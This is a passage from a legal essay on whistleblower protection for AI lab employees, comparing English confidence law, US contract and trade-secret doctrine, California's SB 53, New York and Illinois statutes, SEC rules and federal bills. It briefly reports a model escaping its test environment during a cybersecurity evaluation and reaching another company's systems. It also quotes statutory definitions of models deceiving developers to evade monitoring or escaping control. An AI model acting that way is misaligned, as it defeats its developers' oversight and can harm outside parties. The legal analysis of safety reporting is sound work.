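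The factor about past misconduct should be less of an obstacle in most AI cases. The serious incident in example B is over, but the company's failure to report it continues, and its cause may too. Example A concerns a model that the company still has. An employee who reveals that a company once ran a careless test on a model it has since deleted would have a weaker case.

The detectives' contract also required them to warn the owners' lawyers before disclosing anything and to hand over confidential material on request. According to the High Court summary, they had no public-interest defence for breaking these promises, since keeping them would not have prevented disclosure. That reasoning seems a little unrealistic, because a company warned of a disclosure can ask a judge for an injunction the same day, and an employee who has returned the documents may have no evidence left to show a regulator.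 An employee who can rely on a whistleblower statute might do better than the detectives, who offered no evidence of any Cypriot whistleblowing law.

### Decisions since 2020

Later English cases have applied this approach with little change. In 2021, the High Court held that the defence is available even for unlawfully obtained information, in a dispute over emails that the new owner of a wedding venue had read and shared (Mark and Sainter, 2021, *'Brake-ing' news*). According to Bird & Bird's *Breach of confidence public interest defence*, the court wanted the law to develop consistently in confidence and privacy claims. So an employee who had no right to open a file does not automatically lose the defence, although how they obtained it may create other legal problems.

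Commercial secrets have fared well in court. Around the start of 2020, iron-ore producers decided to enforce the confidentiality of a discount that price-reporting agencies had been publishing since 2014. Simkins' *High court injunction to maintain confidence in pricing discounts* describes how they got an injunction despite having done nothing for years. A court would not necessarily refuse to protect an AI company's secrets because the company had delayed.

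In the High Court case *Gap Group North East Limited v Paul Palmer* (2023), a director of a waste company fell out with his managing director over what his shares would be worth in a sale. He emailed confidential information and allegations of bribery to twelve recipients, including competitors. He admitted liability in full after giving evidence at trial, so the judge did not have to rule on whether the public interest could excuse any of the disclosure.

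Using documents in litigation does not free the employee to publish them either. In *Payone v Logo*, a former employee had used his old employer's confidential documents in an open employment tribunal, and the High Court held that they remained confidential (11KBW, 2024). An AI lab employee who produces a test report as evidence in a dismissal claim should not assume that the report is no longer confidential.

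### Whether an employee can know in advance

These cases support the complaint that nobody can predict how a judge will weigh the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories*, the first judge and the appeal court both accepted that the defence did not require wrongdoing, but only the appeal court lifted the injunction. In *ABC*, two courts considered the same agreements within three months and reached opposite conclusions. Days after the court granted the injunction, Lord Hain used his freedom to speak in Parliament to name the executive as Sir Philip Green (Bridgman Baker, *ABC v Telegraph Media Group, NDAs and interim injunctions*, 2018). An engineer at an AI company cannot rely on a member of the Lords to disclose test results in this way.

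Defenders of the English approach answer that the weighing is more orderly than it looks. The High Court in *Saab* described it as an evaluation and not an unfettered discretion, and an employee can learn a good deal from its factors about what to do. Mayer Brown suggests limiting the disclosure carefully and checking beforehand that the evidence supports it. Egdell did something similar before the later cases were decided. He asked for consent, disclosed only to the responsible authorities, and sent a report whose reasoning they could examine.

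Advice is harder to get than this suggests, because the detectives' lawyers were not proper recipients either. Unless a statute protects the conversation, an employee might have to describe the problem to a lawyer without handing over the documents.

There is doubt about what counts as a "serious misdeed", so the iniquity rule is not always more predictable. Where it is clear, it often requires the employee to keep quiet. The researchers in examples A and D would have more certainty under this narrower rule, but no chance of a defence.

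The factors predict some results much better than others. *Egdell* and most of *Saab* support a researcher who sends a few relevant pages about a continuing danger to an authority that can act on them. A researcher who gives the same pages to a newspaper has to rely mainly on *Lion Laboratories*, a pretrial ruling about a machine already being used to help convict people.

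## When American courts refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement

An AI employee in the United States has no general public-interest defence like the one English courts recognise, but American judges can reach some of the same results in other ways. They may refuse to enforce a contract that violates public policy, excuse the disclosure of a trade secret that bears on health or safety, award damages for a dismissal, or decline to stop someone from publishing. Each of these has its own conditions, so an employee who succeeds on one ground can still lose on another.

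### Contracts contrary to public policy

In contract cases, American judges often follow a Restatement, a non-binding summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reproduced in RVCC's college textbook chapter *Legality*, a court should not enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

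In favour of enforcement, the court considers:

- what the parties could justifiably expect;
- what a party would forfeit if the court refused to enforce the term;
- any special public interest in enforcing it.

Against enforcement, it considers:

- the strength of the policy, as legislation or earlier decisions show it;
- how likely a refusal is to further that policy;
- how serious and deliberate any misconduct was;
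- how directly the misconduct is connected with the term.

The word "clearly" favors the employer, because the contract remains enforceable when the case is evenly balanced. American judges must also find the policy in legislation or precedent, so they have less room than English judges to apply their own view of what the public should know.

Still, a court can find a policy against enforcement even if no law bans exactly what the company did. In 1988 a California appeal court refused to enforce promissory notes from the sale of a business that made marijuana pipes. Making the pipes was legal when the parties signed, but the court inferred a policy from the statute against the drug. The researcher in example A might similarly argue that laws against biological weapons imply a policy against hiding a model that could help someone make one. That argument is a stretch, because the buyer and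 seller in the California case both knew that customers would use the products illegally, whereas an AI company may be keeping its model secret to prevent illegal use.

The leading case on confidentiality agreements is the Tenth Circuit's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972), a federal appeal from Oklahoma. Charles Lachman and his partners held an oil and gas lease, and in 1967 they hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well under a contract that forbade it to tell anyone else the results. The survey showed that below about 6,800 feet the well crossed under a neighbouring tract, so it was producing the neighbours' oil and gas. Sperry-Sun's employees told the neighbours, who sued and won the proceeds. Lachman then sued Sperry-Sun for breach of contract and lost.

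Lachman's side described the trespass as unintentional, and nobody accused them of dishonesty. The judges thought this made no difference, because Oklahoma statutes gave the gas to the neighbours, whose loss was the same whether or not it was intended. The judges also worried about people who only suspect a crime. If courts enforced the promise, such a person would have to break it "hoping an actual crime is eventually proven", or keep quiet and let a possible crime go unnoticed.

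This rule is more generous to the discloser than the Australian iniquity rule, under which two of the judges in *Karas* thought that even negligence would not count. It could help the engineer in example B, whose company has missed a legal deadline for reporting an incident. But Lachman lost because a statute specified who owned the gas, and the researcher in example D, who expects a future model to escape human control, has no such statute to rely on.

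Courts are even less willing to enforce a contract that keeps information from a government agency. In the mid-1990s the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, was investigating three complaints of sexual harassment at the drug company Astra. At least eleven employees had signed settlements promising not to file charges with the agency or help anyone who did. One former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but her settlement prevented her from disclosing it. The agency asked ninety employees for information and heard back from twenty-six, although nobody could prove why the others didn't reply.

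In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc* (1996), the First Circuit held that employees' promises in settlements not to help the agency were void. The judges weighed the agency's need for witnesses against the value of settling disputes privately. Letting employees talk would not reopen their settlements, so companies would have almost as much reason to settle as before. Astra argued that the agency could issue a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence, and that employees need not speak until they received one. The judges disagreed and allowed employees to volunteer information. They reasoned that an employee's right to talk to the agency exists to protect the public, so it is not "a right that an employer can purchase from an employee".

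If an AI company pays a departing researcher well for a promise of silence, that promise might therefore be less enforceable than the company expects. The English judges in *ABC* gave extra weight to promises made in settlements, but the case involved a newspaper, and they too expected such agreements to allow reports to regulators.

The First Circuit did not decide whether employees could validly promise never to file charges. It called the question close, and the EEOC did not need new charges because it was already investigating. Yet the agency can investigate only after someone files a charge, so a promise not to file may matter most when nobody outside the company knows about the problem. In later guidance that cites the case, the EEOC argued that agreements not to cooperate with it deprive it of evidence and encourage future violations.

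Ten years later, in *Saini v. International Game Technology* (2006), a federal district judge in Nevada applied the *Astra* balancing test and ruled for the employer. Baljit Saini had been a technical trainer at International Game Technology, a maker of gambling machines, which fired him in 2004. He then read in a newspaper that the company was suing a casino over unpaid bills, and offered the casino his opinion on why its machines malfunctioned. The casino paid him as an expert witness, and he gave it internal notes on faults and confidential repair instructions. The judge ordered him to stop disclosing confidential information and to return the documents.

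The judge gave several reasons. The agreements were ordinary confidentiality agreements, unlike Astra's, which the company had designed to stifle evidence. Letting employees disregard them would seriously weaken trade-secret protection. And the faulty gambling machines did not endanger the general public, either physically or financially. That last reason is some help to an AI employee, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid plainly would endanger the public, but the judge did not have to decide a case like that. Garfield (1998), a *Cornell Law Review* article that applied section 178 to promises of silence, also placed trade-secret agreements among the cases with powerful arguments for enforcement.

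Saini's motive also counted against him. He admitted that he had testified only for the money, and the judge suggested that an agreement might be unenforceable against an employee who discloses wrongdoing "for a purely public purpose". An American engineer who sells the story or takes the documents to a rival lab may therefore have lost a good argument, although the English court in *Lion Laboratories* thought motive irrelevant. An agreement also does not lapse because the employee has concluded that the company broke the law. The Nevada judge insisted, much as Bingham did in the psychiatrist's case, that the person who wants to speak does not get to make that decision.

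A court may also protect some of an employee's disclosures but not others, depending on who received them. Charles Erhart, a former internal auditor at the American bank BofI, made disclosures to recipients ranging from the federal government to his mother, according to the law firm Littler. The judge accepted that the bank had legitimate reasons for its confidentiality agreement, including protecting trade secrets and customers' private information. But according to Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017), the policy of protecting whistleblowers clearly outweighed those reasons for his reports to two federal regulators. If the bank could prove at trial that Erhart had also leaked information to the press, which he denied, his whistleblower defences would not protect him from liability for breach of contract.

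### The privilege to reveal a trade secret

A company can also sue for misappropriation of a trade secret. Section 40 of the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* makes an employee liable for disclosing an employer's trade secret without consent. Comment c, an explanatory note to the section, describes the law as unclear for people who disclose a secret without trying to profit from it. A former employee who publishes secrets in revenge for a dismissal is liable. But a court is likely to recognise a privilege (a legal excuse) if the information is relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), or to another matter of substantial public concern. Whether the privilege applies depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person got the information.

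This seems to help the researcher in example A. The comment mentions health and safety separately from crimes and torts, so a dangerous test result might qualify even if the company has broken no law.

Section 40 does not, however, govern claims for breach of contract, including breach of a promise not to disclose a trade secret. Almost every AI employee has made that promise. The company could sue only for breach of the agreement, and the court would then have to weigh the interests under section 178. The researcher could still argue that a danger serious enough to justify the privilege is also a strong reason not to enforce the contract.

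It is unclear how far courts have adopted the privilege. Varadarajan (*Fordham Law Review*, 2014) complained that trade-secret law makes no allowance for a departing employee who discloses public health risks. In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, thought courts had recognised a limited privilege, but he called the test for it "murky" and noted that trade-secret law had no express exception for the public interest. On either account, an employee would be unwise to rely on the privilege without good legal advice.

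Menell developed the argument in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (*California Law Review*, 2017). He complained that companies had begun to sue whistleblowers, and even their lawyers, over routine confidentiality agreements. Because courts weigh several factors case by case, a company could sue an employee who had told only the government, even though the secret was still safe. The employee would probably need a lawyer to assess the risk, and showing the lawyer the evidence might increase that risk. Menell added that most potential whistleblowers do not know that the privilege exists.

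Menell wanted Congress to replace this uncertainty with a fixed rule protecting confidential disclosures to government officials and the employee's own lawyer, and disclosures in a lawsuit over retaliation. Companies would have to mention the rule in their confidentiality agreements. He thought legitimate secrets would stay protected, since officials face penalties for leaking them and lawyers have a duty of confidentiality.

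Congress adopted much of Menell's proposal in 2016, when it created a federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations of law. But Menell was writing about fraud and other illegal conduct, and his fixed rule does little for an AI employee who has found a danger that no law forbids. That employee still depends on the older, more vaguely worded privilege in comment c.

### Dismissal in California

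An employee who wins on the contract and on trade secrets can still lose their job. In California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, employees can claim damages if a dismissal violates fundamental public policy. The state's Supreme Court made this exception to at-will employment in *Tameny v Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a case brought by a man who said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices.

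In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the California Supreme Court considered whether a policy was fundamental. Richard Green had inspected aircraft parts for Ralee since 1968. He said that in 1990 he began to notice the company shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. Over the next two years he complained to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but never to anyone outside the company. He said that Ralee changed its practices for one customer, Northrop, but kept sending defective parts to Boeing. In March 1991 the company closed its night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him. It kept some night inspectors who had less experience.

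Ralee argued that it could lawfully have fired Green for complaining, because no statute or constitutional provision specifically prohibited what he accused it of doing. Green had cited only the Federal Aviation Act as a whole, and the appeal court itself found the safety regulations under the Act that applied. The Supreme Court held by five votes to two that such regulations can be a source of fundamental policy, because Congress had authorised them to keep aircraft safe. Green's claim could go ahead, though he would still have to prove that Ralee dismissed him for his complaints and not for lack of orders.

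The court required a link to enacted law because it did not trust judges to make policy. In an earlier case it had described "public policy" as "notoriously resistant to precise definition" and said that judges should defer to the legislature. A policy must therefore be "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision or, after *Green*, to a regulation that carries out a statute. It must also have existed when the employee was dismissed, and it must protect the public, not just the employer or the employee. Other states set different limits. Texas, for instance, has largely confined its exception to employees who refuse to do something illegal.

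California's rule works well for aircraft parts because regulators have written detailed rules about them. American law has few such rules on how safe an AI model must be. The engineer in example B could cite SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents, and reporting a violation of a statute for the public's benefit is one of the standard grounds for a claim. The researcher in example D has only a professional judgement to rely on, and a California court would probably dismiss that claim even if it believed everything the researcher said.

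In Example C, much depends on a recent statute, SB 53. In a 1994 case against the brewer Anheuser-Busch, the California Supreme Court refused to let employees use wrongful-dismissal claims to enforce "an employer's internal policies". On that reasoning, a company could have fired someone for objecting that it had skipped the tests in its own safety framework. SB 53 changes this for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework and follow it.

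Employees of smaller companies may still be unprotected. In another 1994 case, a worker claimed that his employer had dismissed him because of his age. California's statute against age discrimination covered only employers with at least five employees, and his had fewer. The court held that, because of this exemption, the state had no fundamental policy against age discrimination by such small firms. By the same reasoning, an AI company below SB 53's computing threshold could argue that the state has no fundamental policy requiring it to report incidents.

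*Green* protects some employees who report concerns only within the company. The court allowed the employee's claim even though California's whistleblower statute then covered only reports to public agencies. Legislators have since extended the statute to internal reports.

In a 1988 case, the court also tested whether a dismissal violated public policy by asking whether the employee could lawfully have agreed with the company to stay silent. He had told management that his supervisor had a history of embezzlement. The court thought he could have agreed to keep such information to himself, so the dismissal was not a violation. An AI lab employee could argue the converse, that if a promise to hide a danger from a regulator would be void, the company may not fire someone for refusing to hide it.

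### Injunctions against publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, so American courts are very reluctant to grant a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In the late 1990s a student named Robert Lane ran a website about Ford. Anonymous sources, probably current or former Ford employees, left confidential documents at his house or truck, or mailed them to him. He published material on problems with a Mustang engine and on the company's plans for fuel economy and emissions. When Ford told him it would sue, he put about forty more documents online.

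In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), Judge Nancy Edmunds of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found substantial evidence that Lane had violated the state's trade-secret law, but she refused to stop him from publishing Ford's secrets. She reasoned that an injunction would be justified only if publication threatened an interest "more fundamental than the First Amendment itself", and that a company's commercial interest in its secrets was not enough. Three decades earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a classified study of the Vietnam War, and Edmunds did not think Ford's secrets were more explosive. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that Ford decided not to appeal.

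A website that received an AI company's internal test results could rely on this decision. Its case would be weaker if the documents explained how to make a biological weapon, because courts have said they may permit prior restraints when publication would cause great and certain harm. The usual example is publishing troop movements in wartime.

The employee who leaked the results could not expect the same treatment. Edmunds limited her reasoning to cases without "a confidentiality agreement or fiduciary duty between the parties". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty. Lane had never worked for Ford, but Saini had signed agreements with his employer, and the judge who silenced him saw no constitutional right at stake.

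A court's refusal to stop publication does not rule out later penalties. Ford lost only its request for an order against publishing, and Edmunds noted that a criminal prosecution might still be possible. A company could also claim damages from the employee for breaking a promise of confidentiality. A private company that fires the leaker does not violate the First Amendment, which restrains only the government.

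Lane's sources were also in a weak position because Edmunds, before her ruling, had ordered him to give Ford a sworn statement identifying each document's source by name or description. Lane contested the order's ban on publishing but accepted this requirement. The sources' best protection was that Lane said he didn't know who they were.

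## American whistleblower statutes and AI

An American employee who relies on judge-made rules learns only after speaking whether they apply. A legislature can settle more of this beforehand by naming the dangers that employees may report and forbidding companies to silence or punish those who report them. California did so for AI in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York has an older statute that applies to every industry and is broader than SB 53 in several ways. None of the several proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026.

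### The argument for naming the dangers

A whistleblower statute is most useful before anything has gone wrong. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the employee would have had any protection, because the company might not yet have broken any law.

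Legislators can also design rules to counter the ways an industry keeps its staff quiet. At AI companies these include broad confidentiality agreements and the threat of losing shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues say the law gave him little help. They note that Congress protected whistleblowers in finance only after disasters, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that Congress has no reason to wait for a disaster in AI, because insiders have already described how companies discourage them from speaking.

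A precise list of dangers omits any that the drafters did not think of. Broad wording such as "substantial and specific danger" omits fewer, but employees have to guess how a court will apply it, which is the usual complaint about the English approach. SB 53 leans towards precision. New York's statute is broader, and most people with a safety concern would probably be better off under it.

### Who can use SB 53

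SB 53's whistleblower terms are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. Most of them protect only a "covered employee", whom section 1107, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
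- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk that somebody steals a model's weights. That reading would cover a large share of a lab's staff, while the narrowest would cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to safety, but thinks courts may have to decide.

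The researcher in example A, who tests whether models could help make biological weapons, is almost certainly covered, but a marketing colleague who sees the same result probably isn't. LawAI sees some advantage in this distinction, because the people responsible for a risk are usually the best judges of it. The distinction also partly answers the worry that the most alarmed employee would decide for everyone.

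LawAI is more critical of the exclusion of contractors. AI companies often hire outsiders for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). An outside tester who got the result in example A would owe the company a duty of confidence but have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it. A firm that provides evaluations would also have no protection, even if it lost the company's business for helping a government investigation. A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they are legally an employee. LawAI also regrets that the protection does not extend to relatives, since in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI and a company could retaliate against either.

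The employer must also be a frontier developer, and some of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a publicly known large one. Companies do not always reveal how much computing power they use, so an employee who works on training may know better than the public whether the statute applies.

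### What SB 53 lets them report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A danger does not have to involve a broken law, which is new in California. But it must fit a detailed definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

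- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. Section 1107 also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from the federal government's lawful activities, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model does not materially contribute to the harm.

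LawAI objects that the numerical threshold is hard for an employee to calculate and seems to make a risk of 49 deaths too small to report. Lowering the number would not resolve some of its other objections. A model might endanger hundreds of people through separate accidents at different times, none of which would be a big enough "single incident" to qualify. The definition also leaves out any cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

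That last gap could affect Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which users could carry out cyberattacks with a newly released model. If the model needed a person to direct each step, the danger alone would not qualify. But the company in the case had also publicly misdescribed its test results, and an employee might still be able to report that. SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

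Employees can also report violations of SB 53's other transparency rules. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must publish a report on a new model's features and risks before deploying it. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. In example B a developer misses a deadline, and in example C a developer violates its framework, so neither employee would have to estimate how many people might die.

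Example A is less straightforward because a dangerous test result is not an incident. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about every such danger, although large developers must submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. If the company omits the result from its summary, it may be up to the researcher to tell the government.

### Contracts and the anonymous channel

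A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these disclosures to a permitted recipient, such as the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Its contracts with covered employees also may not block reports that California's general whistleblower statute protects. An agreement as broad as xAI's could still stop an engineer from telling a rival how the company trains its models, but the company could not use it to stop a protected report about a dangerous model.

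This is a considerable improvement on American common law, under which the employee would have to show that public policy "clearly" outweighs enforcement of the contract. Some uncertainty remains because Section 1107.1 does not expressly grant immunity from a trade-secret claim, as the federal provision does for confidential reports of suspected violations of law. If the company sued an employee after a protected report, the employee could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, or an attempt to enforce a forbidden contract. The argument seems strong, but courts have had less than a year to consider it.

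SB 53 also requires developers to tell employees about these rights. A developer can either post a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and get an acknowledgement.

A large developer must also provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

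LawAI likes this channel because the board will learn what employees are worried about and how well the company is responding. But it warns that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe the report. If the company worked out who had sent a sincere but poorly supported report, it could punish the sender without violating section 1107.1. On a small safety team, the sender might be easy to identify.

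### What an employee can win

Retaliation is often hard to prove because the employer can give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Within the preceding weeks, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right, and a court may find it difficult too.

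SB 53 divides the burden of proof when an employee claims to have been dismissed for making a protected report. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, so a company with a thin or recently assembled file on the employee's poor performance might well fail to meet it.

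The employee can also ask for an injunction while the case continues, although employers have usually sought the injunctions in confidentiality disputes. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the statute, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The company cannot put the order on hold by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. With an injunction, an engineer might be back at work, and still earning shares, long before trial.

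An employee who wins the case may recover legal fees. The state's penalties are much weaker. LawAI calls the $10,000 maximum for each violation of the whistleblower rules "meagre", since the maximum for other breaches of SB 53 is $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. LawAI accepts that damages from a lawsuit could be a better deterrent. An early employee who lost several million dollars in shares could ask for far more than $10,000, but someone who joined last month would have much less to claim.

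### California's general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It covers marketing employees as well as safety researchers, but not contractors, and it does not protect reports about dangers that are legal. SB 53 left Section 1102.5 in place, and an employee may use both laws.

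SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful by imposing new legal duties on AI companies. Any employee of a large frontier developer can now report to the Attorney General that the company has violated its safety framework. LawAI thinks this is the first time employees have been protected for correcting their company's statements about its framework, though only when they make the correction to the authorities.

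The engineer in example B also does not need to be a covered employee. Under section 1102.5, reasonable cause to believe that the company missed the deadline is enough, and the engineer may have it after reading the internal messages about the incident. The burden of proof is divided in the same way.

Unlike section 1107.1, however, section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade-secret information. An engineer using section 1102.5 to disclose that an incident report was late would be wise to state the dates and what happened, and to leave out how the model works. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials might still defeat a trade-secret lawsuit.

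### New York and Illinois

New York Labor Law section 740 solves several of these problems. It protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors who are not themselves employers. They may report a suspected violation of law or anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not appear on a list of AI disasters, and LawAI says significant harm to a single person can be enough.

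The researcher in example A could therefore make a confidential report to a public body in New York without having to estimate possible deaths. An outside tester or a researcher who had resigned could do the same. In most cases they would first have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Example D would be harder, because even a well-informed general fear about a future model may not be "specific".

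A successful claimant in New York can get reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees. The court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. New York's civil penalty is no larger than California's, but the possibility of punitive damages should deter a rich company more. If the claim had no basis in law or fact, the court may order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees.

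Section 740 has no express ban like SB 53's on confidentiality agreements. If a company sued a New York employee for breach of contract, the employee would still have to argue that enforcing the agreement violated public policy or that the lawsuit was retaliation. Employees also can't simply choose the state with the better protection. LawAI notes that California's Labor Code applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, and a researcher who has always worked in San Francisco would have trouble claiming New York's protection.

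New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is unconfirmed whether the final versions of these acts include whistleblower terms, but employees in both states have considerable protection without them. Once an act makes it unlawful to hide an incident, section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a New York worker who reports the violation.

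Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they describe New York as the exception. Since 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. An Illinois employee might therefore be able to report a dangerous model even if the company had fully complied with SB 315.

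### Reports to the securities regulator

AI lab employees can also report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the SEC about such a violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. The rule applies to both private and listed companies, and it also protects communications by contractors and former staff.

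The SEC can fine a company over an agreement that could discourage whistleblowing without finding an employee whom the agreement silenced. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews without permission from its lawyers, although the SEC knew of no case in which this had kept someone from coming forward. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any reward for whistleblowing. The SEC pays these rewards from the penalties it collects. In a case with penalties of over $1 million, a reward can be 10% to 30% of the money collected.

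In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty, so it is unclear whether the agreements broke the rule.

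Securities law protects investors, which limits its use for reporting safety risks. If the company in example C had told investors that it ran every test in its framework, an employee could report that it had misled them about something important. The researcher in example D would need a similar false statement to report, because a fear about the next model does not by itself involve a securities violation.

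A fine under Rule 21F-17 does not compensate the employee, but an employee whom the company punishes for reporting to the SEC can sue under the Dodd-Frank Act for reinstatement and double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this remedy is only for people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. An engineer who tells a manager that investors received a false account of the tests, and is fired before reporting to the SEC, cannot use it.

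### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower statute written for the AI industry. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a House version. The bill would protect current and former employees, according to CongressDocket, an unofficial summary. They could report violations of federal law related to AI, failures to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, and security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the senator's office, lists the remedies as reinstatement, back pay and compensation for damages.

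Twenty-two groups later wrote to the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. They argued that technology workers had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill's test of a "substantial and specific" danger suits uncertain risks better than SB 53's threshold does. Federal law has used the same words to protect government employees for decades, and courts have not required those employees to foresee a catastrophe.

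AIWI and CARMA (2026), two organisations that study AI whistleblowing and AI risk, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, because they consider them undefined. Under that wording, an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The researcher in example A might not be protected on the day after the test, because the company would hardly have had time to respond. The wording could give the company a chance to fix a problem before the government hears about it, but the bill should then specify how long the employee has to wait.

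On 24 June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues say that this version also covers contractors. The amendment was one of more than two hundred that senators submitted that day. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could take it up but had not yet added it to the bill.

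It is unconfirmed whether the final text of the bill kept the whistleblower amendment. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Even if that text kept the amendment, the protections would take effect only if both chambers passed the bill and it became law.

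Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader federal law in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues approve of them only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

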